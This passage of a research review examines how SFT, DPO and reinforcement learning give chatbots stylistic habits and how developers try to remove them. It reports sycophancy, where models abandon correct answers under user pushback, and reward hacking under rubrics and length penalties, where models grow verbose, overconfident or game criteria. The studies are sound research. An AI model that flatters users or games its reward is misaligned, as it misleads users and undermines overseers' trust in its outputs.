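A branching factor of 4 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if choosing among four equally likely tokens. On a story-writing task, SFT reduced the branching factor of OLMo 2 7B by 42.3 percent and DPO reduced it by 20.5 percent. In the 13B model, DPO had the larger effect, 25.6 percent against 14.9 percent for SFT. In another group's models, SFT reduced the branching factor from 4.05 to 2.35, and either DPO or an older form of reinforcement learning reduced it to about 2.17. One task and one model of each size are not enough to tell whether the reversal in OLMo 2 comes from size, differences in training, or chance.

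Yang and colleagues also suggest how a little training could have such a large effect. They let a small chatbot supply single words whenever a large base model gave no next word a high probability. Most of these words came near the beginning of an answer, and the base model's later word choices also narrowed. An opening such as "Sure" may lead a base model into a kind of text that it already continues predictably. If so, training that changes only the opening words could also change the style of the rest of the answer.

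*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared Olmo 3 and Tülu 3 on 25 measures after each training stage to examine whether different models come to sound alike. The distance between the two models' answers in overall meaning fell from 0.252 after SFT to 0.172 after DPO and 0.164 after reinforcement learning. However, each model acquired its own way of opening and closing an answer and of using headings during SFT, and by the end of training the two differed even more on these features. The density of their lists became more similar. Preference training can therefore make two chatbots' answers more similar in meaning while their stock phrases become more different, a pattern that a single similarity score would not show.

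### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy has the best stage-by-stage evidence, though the results disagree. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 checkpoints from five families on multiple-choice questions. In one test, the prompt included a suggestion such as "I think the answer is B", and every base model moved toward the suggested answer. Both the base models and their post-trained versions gave more weight to a professor than to an unreliable stranger.

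In the other test, the user waited for an answer and then objected without giving a reason. The three base models that could be tested mostly kept their answers, but every post-trained model gave up correct answers more often than its base did. This tendency was already present after SFT. DPO reduced it in Tülu 3, but it grew at every stage in OLMo 2.

*The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (Huang and Cai, 2026) covers 741 checkpoints, mostly from pretraining, of 30 models. The researchers inserted a verdict on a moral question as if the model had already given it, had the user disagree, and measured how much more often the model switched its verdict than after a neutral remark. In most model families, switching was already common before post-training. In Olmo 3 7B, the extra switching rose from 24 to 59 percentage points within 2,000 steps, when midtraining introduced data that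 contained instructions. In the first version of Apertus, it stayed low until supervised fine-tuning, which raised it from 10 to 27 points.

Yao and colleagues found that base models mostly stuck to their answers in conversation, while Huang and Cai found that they mostly gave in. Several differences between the experiments could explain this. Huang and Cai supplied the first answer themselves, asked about morals instead of facts, and labeled the speakers in plain text. Yao and colleagues let each model answer for itself and prompted base models in the chat format of their post-trained versions. Base models have no settled way of behaving in a conversation, so the format may largely determine the result.

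Huang and Cai also found that how much a model gives in and which questions it gives in on can be shaped at different stages of training. The base model poorly predicted which questions would make the finished model switch. For Tülu 3 8B, using the DPO checkpoint as a predictor removed 85 percent of the remaining error, compared with only 19 percent for the best predictor among other models trained from the same base. A training stage can therefore change where a model gives in without changing the average. Similarly, a chatbot might write "goblin" equally often before and after DPO, but use it in tax advice instead of fantasy stories.

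### From a stage to a cause

*This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) found that Olmo 3.1 32B's agreement with a user's stated view rose most sharply at DPO, from 19 to 42 on the paper's scale. The Olmo 3 family's preference labels came from a rule about model size and from an automated grader, so this rise is not evidence about human raters, even though people associate preference training with them.

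Peng and colleagues propose a better test for the Mandarin construction. Researchers would start from the same SFT model, edit only the preference pairs that contain the construction, and repeat the training with several random seeds. If the construction then stopped becoming more common, the original pairs would be the cause.

Conversely, a change during SFT can come from human feedback on another model. Suppose OpenAI's raters liked a certain phrase and GPT-4 learned to use it. If the Allen Institute then trained Olmo 3 Instruct on GPT-4's answers, the phrase would first appear in Olmo during SFT. Comparing checkpoints would correctly show when Olmo picked up the phrase, but not that OpenAI's raters were the original cause. The base model has the same problem, because midtraining data can contain instructions and answers, and web text now includes a lot of chatbot prose.

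Olmo 3's training data is public, so researchers could trace some of the stylistic habits it picked up from older models. They could count the em dashes in each older model's SFT answers, then train separate copies of Olmo, each on one model's answers. If the copy trained on GPT-4.1's answers used far more em dashes than the copy trained on GPT-3.5's, the habit would have come from GPT-4.1. The experiment wouldn't show how GPT-4.1 acquired it.

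A stage's effect also depends on the stages before it. DPO removed little diversity from Think partly because SFT had already removed most of it, and the same DPO data might have had a large effect on a model with more diversity left. Which stage contributed more can also depend on whether the change is measured in added uses or as a ratio. Suppose a phrase appears in 1 of every 1,000 answers from the base model, 10 after SFT and 60 after DPO. DPO added 50 of the 59 extra uses, but SFT multiplied the rate by ten and DPO only by six. A study should therefore report the rate at every checkpoint and not only each stage's share of the change.

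The change from the base model to SFT is the hardest to measure, because a base model may not answer a question given on its own. Peng and colleagues therefore gave base models prompts in a question-and-answer format, and Qiu and colleagues showed them three examples. Because those examples can suggest a style, Qiu and colleagues treat the base model only as a reference point. The comparison between SFT and DPO is more reliable, since both checkpoints can answer the same prompt in the same format.

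Finally, an open model can reveal little about a habit it doesn't have. The commercial models that Peng and colleagues tested used the Mandarin construction several times as often as most of the open checkpoints, so the main cause may be a step that the open developers never took. Similarly, *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* reports that recent commercial models resist being led by a "right?" at the end of a question, but that none of the open models did at any stage. Commercial developers could compare their own saved checkpoints, and counting a phrase in each one's output would take very little computation compared with training the model.

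## Attempts to remove stylistic habits

Developers can try to remove a stylistic habit by changing the raters, the reward, the training examples or the instructions given to the finished chatbot. How much they can learn about the habit's cause from a fix depends on how it works. Removing one suspected source and nothing else is a good test, and if the habit persists, other sources are enough to sustain it. Many fixes, however, leave the source in place and counteract its effect. For example, an instruction never to mention goblins could work equally well whether the habit came from raters, an automated grader or fantasy novels in the pretraining text, so its success is not evidence of the source.

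### Calibrating raters

Calibration, the process of getting raters to apply the same standards, begins with written criteria. Lambert describes detailed instructions on priorities and difficult cases that the developer and the data company agree on before labeling starts. A developer that wanted fewer ship metaphors could add a rule that a metaphor counts in an answer's favor only if it makes the advice clearer. But the developer has to know about a habit to write such a rule, and Lambert notes that the criteria developers think to include often don't cover raters' tendency to reward flattery.

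Training rounds come next. In a typical six-week contract, the data company delivers a batch of labels each week. The developer uses the early batches to find misunderstandings and narrow the instructions, and usually discards more data from them than from later batches.

The developer can also mix in items with known answers, sometimes called golden questions, to catch raters who are careless or have misunderstood the criteria. This works for factual errors, but *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) points out that preference data has no ground truth to check against, and raters differ. For a stylistic habit, the developer would have to decide what the correct answer is. For example, it could include pairs of responses that differ only in whether they contain a ship metaphor, and count only "about the same" as correct.

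Agreement checks compare raters with each other or with their own earlier choices. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same answer 68 percent of the time. They kept their preference in 34 of the 46 cases where they had first called an answer "much better", but in only 17 of the 29 where they had called it "slightly better". The researchers therefore tested models only on the strong preferences. If style mostly decides close calls, dropping the slight preferences would remove many labels based on style, along with some information about content. Raters' standards can also drift during a project. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers whether changes in a rater's state while labeling systematically distort the labels, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, recommends calibration tasks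 and periodic audits to catch drift.

Finally, the developer can correct statistically for differences between raters. A simple version assumes that

log-odds of choosing answer A = difference in quality + (shared taste + rater's own taste) × difference in style

With enough labels from each person, the developer can estimate how far that person's taste differs from the average and remove the difference, but the taste that labelers share remains. If the developer measures the style, it can estimate the shared taste too, but it can't tell from the labels whether that taste is a bias or a sensible judgment that the style improves answers.

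Suppose raters choose the answer with a ship metaphor 54 percent of the time on average, with individual raters ranging from 44 to 64 percent. A perfect correction for differences between raters would in effect make each of them choose it 54 percent of the time. The raters would look more consistent, but the reward model would still learn a preference that, at a beta of 0.05, multiplies the odds of a ship metaphor by about 25. If the rating criteria cause a habit, calibrating raters could strengthen it. For example, if raters judged answers by OpenAI's Nerdy prompt, more practice in applying it might lead them to reward mentions of goblins more reliably.

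Calibration also can't remove a preference that arises after the raters have finished. For example, some reward models in the experiment by Eisenstein and colleagues led a chatbot to use many more lists, although the raters had shown no overall preference for them.

### What developers have reported about raters

No developer appears to have reported that calibration alone removed a stylistic habit. The closest case is in *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), which describes 15 versions of Meta's model for the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The share of answers with emojis jumped in versions 11 and 12. The developers changed both the raters' guidelines and the mixture of training data for versions 13 to 15, and emojis became less common.

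Meta made the two changes together, so it is unclear whether the raters caused the fall. The fall also reversed only part of the earlier rise, and the share of answers with emojis was still more than three times as high in version 15 as in version 1. Some of that increase may have been intended, since emojis suit a social chatbot.

Meta also tested how much agreement between raters matters. Three people judged each pair, and Meta trained one reward model only on pairs where all three agreed and another on a randomly chosen label for every pair. On new pairs with unanimous labels, the models were 70.9 and 71.0 percent accurate. Random disagreement apparently averaged out during training, consistent with the rule of thumb about noisy human data. A calibration program that only makes raters more consistent might therefore do little to change what the reward model learns, and would have to change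 the raters' average taste to remove a stylistic habit.

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) raises the possibility that some labels come from people who had no preference until the task required an answer. Combining many raters' labels recovers a true preference only if the raters had one. Calibration could make such labels consistent by giving all raters the same rule, but the labels would then reflect the developer's preference.

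Changing who rates the answers can remove a preference that is common in one group but not in another. Ratings from OpenAI's ordinary users and policy experts, for example, produced reward models with different preferences. Lambert credits the researcher John Schulman with the open question of whether the person who writes a prompt should also label the answers. A stranger might be less inclined to favor answers that take the prompt writer's side than Chatbot Arena's voters, who rate answers to their own prompts.

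Meta found that a model trained to predict users' thumbs-up ratings learned to favor flattery, because people often clicked thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery and phrases like "have a good night" are common. The developers used this model only to help rank answers for fine-tuning, and not as a reward in reinforcement learning. The timing of feedback can therefore create a bias even if users don't especially like the style.

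A developer can also ask raters to score content and style separately, then train the reward model on the content scores. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* lists style-specific labels as a remedy for raters' preference for long answers. Meta's raters answered a separate question about whether a response was "templated", meaning it repeated a pattern seen in other responses. The content scores will still depend partly on style, though. The crowdworkers studied by Hosking and colleagues missed more factual errors in answers with a confident tone.

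### Counterfactual examples

Developers can also correct a reward model by adding training pairs that penalize a feature, a method called counterfactual data augmentation. Bharadwaj and colleagues measured the preferences of four reward models, then tried this method on each of the five features they had studied.

The researchers took pairs from the reward models' original training data in which neither answer had the unwanted feature, and had GPT-4o rewrite the rejected answer to add it. Suppose a user asks about the benefits of exercise. The preferred answer explains how exercise lowers inflammation, and the rejected answer says only that it "helps maintain healthy blood pressure and body weight". GPT-4o rewrites the rejected answer so that it refers to "hemodynamic homeostasis". In the new training pair, the original preferred answer is still marked as better and the rewritten answer as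 worse. They mixed such pairs with ordinary ones from Chatbot Arena and trained the reward models further.

Average miscalibration, the share of pairs on which a reward model and the human majority disagree, fell from 39.4 to 32.5 percent. The average gap between how often reward models and people chose the version with the feature fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. Miscalibration fell by 22.8 points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length, but it rose from 12.6 to 17.3 percent for structure (list formatting) and from 40.6 to 44.4 percent for sycophancy.

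Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute the two increases to overcorrection. The reward models had originally chosen lists about as often as people did and sycophantic responses less often, so reducing their preference for either moved them further from human judgments. The increase for sycophancy may be partly noise, because the majority's judgment on those pairs was close to random. The increase for lists is more convincing because people strongly preferred them.

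The way the preference pairs are built makes overcorrection likely. In the added data, a feature such as jargon always appears in an answer that was already worse, so the reward model can learn to penalize jargon everywhere, even in a reply to a cardiologist. Pairing two versions of the same answer, one with jargon and one without, would isolate the feature better. Pairs in which jargon is appropriate and the answer containing it is preferred would teach the reward model when not to penalize it.

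The results show that labeled pairs can change how much a reward model favors jargon, but not that the original labels caused the preference, because the new pairs would counteract it whatever its cause. To test whether the original labels caused it, researchers could balance them so that jargon was equally common in preferred and rejected answers, then retrain the reward model from the start. If the model still favored jargon more than people do, the excess would have to come from something else, such as the base model.

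Overall scores on RewardBench, the public test for reward models, stayed about the same after the correction. Bharadwaj and colleagues call these scores a coarse measure of usefulness. They did not train a chatbot with the corrected reward models.

### Controlling for length and format

A developer can also leave the reward model as it is and adjust its scores. In the simplest method, the developer estimates how many points each extra word is worth when other measured features stay the same, then subtracts them:

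corrected reward = original reward − (points per word × number of words)

The same calculation works for headings, bullet points and bold type. Chatbot Arena uses a version of it called style control to compare chatbots as if their answers had similar length and formatting. This changes the ranking, and it affects the chatbots themselves only to the extent that developers train them to rank well.

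The estimate can't distinguish padding from useful detail. If longer answers to how-to questions score higher because they include a necessary step, subtracting the points for length also penalizes including that step. The correction also penalizes length at the same rate for every prompt, though a 300-word answer may be too long for a question about a film's release date and too short for one about installing a boiler.

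Some developers try to stop the reward model from learning preferences for stylistic features. Meta filtered its preference pairs by differences in length and number of emojis, which made these features less useful for predicting the preferred answer. A 2024 design called ODIN splits the reward into one score for length and another for quality apart from length, so developers can omit the length score during reinforcement learning.

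In *BiasReducer*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) edit a trained reward model by changing only its last step, which multiplies the model's internal activity by a list of weights to produce a score. For each feature, such as length, confidence or flattery, they find a direction along which the internal activity varies with that feature and reduce that direction's influence on the score. They use the strongest edit that keeps the loss of accuracy on ordinary preference pairs within a fixed limit. For a new set of answers, the method selects the edits that seem most relevant.

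Liu and colleagues tested five reward models on human votes from Chatbot Arena in which style and the preferred answer conflict. The edits raised average accuracy by 18 points, from about 33 to 51 percent. Guessing would get 50 percent right, so the edits mostly stopped the reward models from following style and did not make them good at recognizing the preferred answers. Retraining the reward models with an established method raised accuracy by only about 5 points.

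Hiding a feature from the reward model does not always stop a chatbot from using it more during training. Nie and colleagues removed every emoji from answers before the reward model scored them, so an emoji could not affect the score directly. The chatbot's average number of emojis still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 steps of reinforcement learning.

The chatbot's emoji use rose even though emojis were removed from its answers before the reward model scored them, which rules out a direct reward for emojis as the cause. Nie and colleagues attribute the rise to the conversations used as prompts. A language model tends to copy the style of earlier turns, and many of those turns contained emojis. That explains why the chatbot used emojis at all, but not fully why it used more of them as training went on with a fixed set of prompts. The reward model still scored the words around each missing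 emoji. If it gave higher scores to an excited tone, and excited answers contained more emojis, training would increase both. Repeating the experiment with emojis also removed from the earlier turns would help separate the two explanations.

### Whether a corrected reward improves the chatbot

Most tests of these methods cover only the reward model. A few studies from 2025 and 2026 have examined whether a chatbot trained with the corrected reward writes better, which is what matters to users.

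The clearest evidence that changing the reward changes the habit comes from mathematics. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) trained a language model with a reward that favored short answers and varied only how much of that preference it removed. Answers became 35.2 percent shorter during training with no correction, changed in length by −4.2 and +12.8 percent with two intermediate corrections, and became 33.6 percent longer with the full correction. Because only the correction varied and length followed it closely, this is strong evidence that the reward's dependence on length caused the change.

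The experiment also shows that a correction can easily overshoot. A setting between the two intermediate ones would have left length about the same, but the full correction replaced one habit with its opposite. A developer interested only in correct answers would still have chosen the full correction, because it got the paper's best score on a hard mathematics competition, 29.2 percent compared with 21.2 percent before training.

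Liu and colleagues trained two small chatbots with one of their reward models, before and after editing it. In a separate test, they had each chatbot write several answers and used the reward model to pick the best. In both cases, the edited reward model led to answers with less padding and flattery and about the same overall quality. This is direct evidence that a corrected reward can improve style. But a language model, Claude Sonnet 5, judged the answers. The researchers also used the reward model that had gained the most on the Arena test, so the effect may be smaller with others.

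*Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) also trained chatbots with reward models corrected for length, and found no drop in performance on tests of reasoning and knowledge. The scores from its best reward model still had a correlation of 0.468 with length, the lowest of the methods compared.

Correcting a stylistic habit can also create a new problem. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama chatbot with a Skywork reward model and subtracted points for length. With the milder of two penalties, 4 points per 100 tokens, the answers became shorter, but also more confident in tone and less accurate on open-ended factual questions. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change. Training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor accuracy. The researchers repeated each version with four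 random seeds, so the penalty is very likely the cause.

Lamparth and colleagues call this bias substitution, meaning that when a correction blocks one easy way to earn reward, training increases another. A simpler mechanism may also contribute, since dropping phrases such as "I'm not entirely sure" is an easy way to shorten an answer. Dropping them would also raise the answer's score from a Skywork reward model, because Fein and colleagues found that these models penalize hedging.

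The researchers also prove that testers cannot reliably distinguish a successful correction from a substitution or an overcorrection using any score on a fixed set of answers, even if they know the true quality of every answer. This is because training leads a chatbot to write kinds of answers that may be rare in the set. For example, two corrected reward models could give identical scores to every answer in a benchmark but different scores to very short, overconfident answers. A chatbot trained with one of them might then start writing such answers, and testers could not predict this from the benchmark.

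Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published corrections and found none with enough evidence to show that it had removed a bias without causing another problem. They recommend using a corrected reward to train at least two chatbots, or to select their best answers, and reporting changes in length, confidence, flattery and correctness. The later study by Liu and colleagues comes close to this, but its judge scored quality, length and flattery, not confidence.

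### Rubrics as rewards

Developers can replace a reward model with a rubric, a list of written criteria that an automated grader checks one by one. In the usual arrangement, each prompt has its own criteria, and each criterion has a weight:

reward = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all criteria

A reward made of separate weighted criteria is easier to inspect than a reward model's single score. A developer could add the criterion "uses no metaphor that a plain word could replace" and penalize a violation as heavily as a missing fact.

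Rubrics often give style little weight. The instructions for generating rubrics in *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) classify critical facts as essential and style and brevity as optional. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) sorted 12,956 criteria for medical and scientific questions by what they checked. Criteria that rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a type of formatting, had 90.2 percent of the weight. Criteria that required the grader to verify a claim or check that something was absent had 8.6 percent.

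The researchers trained a Qwen model on medical questions with these rubrics and a strong grader. Its answers became much longer and contained more claims, including more false ones. Three leading language models compared the trained model's answers with the original model's on a scale from 1 to 7. Completeness rose by 1.07 points, but conciseness fell by 2.91, relevance by 1.10 and factual correctness by 0.85. The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8 percent of prompts when they used the rubrics, but preferred the original on 78.4 percent when they judged without them.

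In this experiment, the model probably became long-winded because of what the criteria left out. Quality declined even with a strong grader, though a weak one made the decline worse. A model applied the rubrics, so human feedback did not directly affect the reward. Mahmoud and colleagues caution that their evidence is correlational, because they did not retrain the model with more criteria about what to avoid.

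*Autorubric* (2026) found the opposite effect on length. It trained another small Qwen model on prompts with detailed instructions and an average of about seven expert-written criteria each. On new prompts, the model's average answer shrank by 33 percent, from 1,097 to 733 tokens. The model improved most on criteria about style, phrasing and format, and still failed some about facts and content. The two studies are only loosely comparable because their prompts, graders and training differ, but the result shows that rubrics don't necessarily make answers longer.

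In *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*, Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) from Ant Group, a Chinese technology company, tried to use rubrics to make a Qwen model sound less "AI-like" and preachy. One rubric describes a "plain narrative" style with short sentences, concrete details and restrained emotion, and penalizes clichés and any hint of artificiality.

The trained model's average score on tests of writing, emotional intelligence and instruction-following rose from 65.3 to 70.5. The researchers illustrate the change of tone with sample answers but do not measure it. In one sample, a user asks the trained model when it has felt most alive, and it invents a memory of a mountain under the title "The Moment the Mountain Spoke Back", in which "the alpine wind ceased its whisper". Many readers would see this as the kind of writing the rubric was supposed to prevent. The grader may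 have accepted such images as "textured" detail, or the training may have been too weak to remove them.

Huang and colleagues also found that the model quickly learned to satisfy particular criteria without improving. They examined answers with unusually high scores, wrote another rubric against the tricks they found, and used it in later training. This made longer training possible, but it depends on someone noticing each trick. They also report a "seesaw effect", in which training on strict instructions and creative writing together often made overall performance worse, so they trained on the two in stages.

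The way developers produce a rubric also affects the results. *Writer-R1* (2026) compared two ways of having a model write the rubrics used to fine-tune writing models. Rubrics written in one attempt gave no improvement over fine-tuning without a rubric. Rubrics built up in separate steps of finding and combining criteria raised the overall score, and they did better than the single-attempt rubrics in all six kinds of writing tested.

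Rubrics make it easier to study what causes a habit, because a developer can delete one criterion, retrain the model and see whether the habit disappears.

### Filtering the training examples

Filtering tests more directly whether model-written examples spread a habit, because it removes the suspected source. Meta's character chatbot overused expressions such as "OMG" (4.14 percent of responses) and "mind blown" (3.2 percent). The developers wrote a program that removed or reduced repetitive phrases in the supervised fine-tuning examples and reinforcement learning prompts. Such phrases then became 60 percent less common in conversations with users.

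This suggests that the examples and prompts were a substantial cause of the habit. But Meta doesn't report results for the two separately, and its before-and-after comparison doesn't include a version of the chatbot that differed only in the filter. The remaining 40 percent could have come from phrases the program missed, the base model, or the reward.

The effect of OpenAI's filter for creature words is harder to interpret because the company also changed the reward. Training one version with only the filter, one with only the reward change, and one with neither would show how much each change contributed. It would also show whether the original reward would bring back mentions of goblins after the filter had removed them from the training examples.

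Filters can also remove good examples. A filter that deletes every answer containing "troll" will delete explanations of Norwegian folklore and online harassment. Rewriting only the unnecessary uses keeps more of the data, but a person, or another model with its own habits, has to decide which uses are unnecessary. If the remaining examples are just as whimsical, the chatbot may still learn the same style and use creatures that weren't on the filter's list.

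Meta tries to catch new habits before they spread. Its developers track features such as emojis, length and particular phrases, and keep updating the list. For each feature, they compare preferred answers with rejected ones, and answers kept for fine-tuning with those discarded. They also measure each feature after SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. Outsiders make similar stage-by-stage comparisons with open models, but a developer can act on the results before releasing the chatbot.

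### Forbidding words

The quickest fix is an instruction that forbids a word, like the line about goblins that OpenAI added to Codex. It needs no training and is easy to remove. However, *Antislop* (Paech, Roush and colleagues, 2025) warns that such instructions have limited effect and can backfire, because naming the words may make the model more likely to use them. Such an instruction also covers only the words someone thought to list.

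Software can ban a word by making certain tokens impossible to choose, but this often blocks other words that share those tokens. If a model's vocabulary splits "catatonic" into "cat" and "atonic", banning "cat" also blocks every other word that starts with that token.

Paech and colleagues designed a more selective method. Their program lets the model write until a complete forbidden phrase appears, returns to the start of the phrase, makes its first token less likely, and has the model choose again. The new probability of the token is

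old probability × 10^(−10 × strength)

where a strength of 1 amounts to a complete ban. A lower strength allows legitimate uses. Suppose that the strength is 0.2, so the program divides the probability by 100, and that the model considers only tokens at least a tenth as likely as the best one. In an essay about weaving, "tapestry" might have a probability of 0.99 and the next choice, "mural", only 0.0005. After the reduction, "tapestry" is at 0.0099, still about twenty times as likely as "mural", so the model writes it. In an essay about city life, "tapestry" might start at 0.3 and "mixture" at 0.1. The reduction takes "tapestry" to 0.003, and the model chooses another word.

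The method removed all the listed phrases in the main test without reducing the quality of the writing, but it cut generation speed by 69 percent with 1,000 forbidden patterns and by 96 percent with 8,000. To avoid this slowdown, Paech and colleagues also trained the model to avoid the phrases. Their training method, FTPO, uses only the point where a forbidden phrase would begin. After "Once upon a time, Princess", for instance, it lowers the score of "Elara", a name that language models greatly overuse, and raises the scores of several alternatives, such as "Nadia" and "Freya". It stops adjusting an alternative once it is far enough ahead of "Elara", and it keeps the rest of the vocabulary close to its original scores.

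The researchers compared FTPO with DPO on Google's Gemma 3 12B. GPT-5 scored writing quality out of 100, and vocabulary variety is scaled so that the original model's is 100.

| Training | Forbidden patterns | Reduction in their use | Writing quality | Variety of vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 67.8 | 100 |
| FTPO | 2,000 | 92% | 68.9 | 101 |
| FTPO | 8,000 | 83% | 67.5 | 95 |
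| DPO | 2,000 | 82% | 63.0 | 91 |
| DPO | 8,000 | 81% | 54.6 | 74 |

DPO removed most of the forbidden patterns but also damaged the writing and narrowed the vocabulary, so preference training meant to remove a stylistic habit can make a model more repetitive in other ways. FTPO largely avoided these problems in Gemma. Llama 3.3 70B was more easily damaged, so the researchers had to restrict its training, and the forbidden patterns fell by only 66 percent.

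These experiments provide little evidence about the origin of the habits, because the methods work on any phrase the model overuses. They also don't show whether the model starts overusing other phrases instead. FTPO takes its alternatives from names and words that the model already rated as likely, so a model that stops naming characters Elara might start overusing Nadia. A measure of overall vocabulary would barely register that change. The researchers found the original overused phrases by comparing 2,000 of the model's stories with human writing, and repeating that comparison after training would show whether new ones had replaced them.
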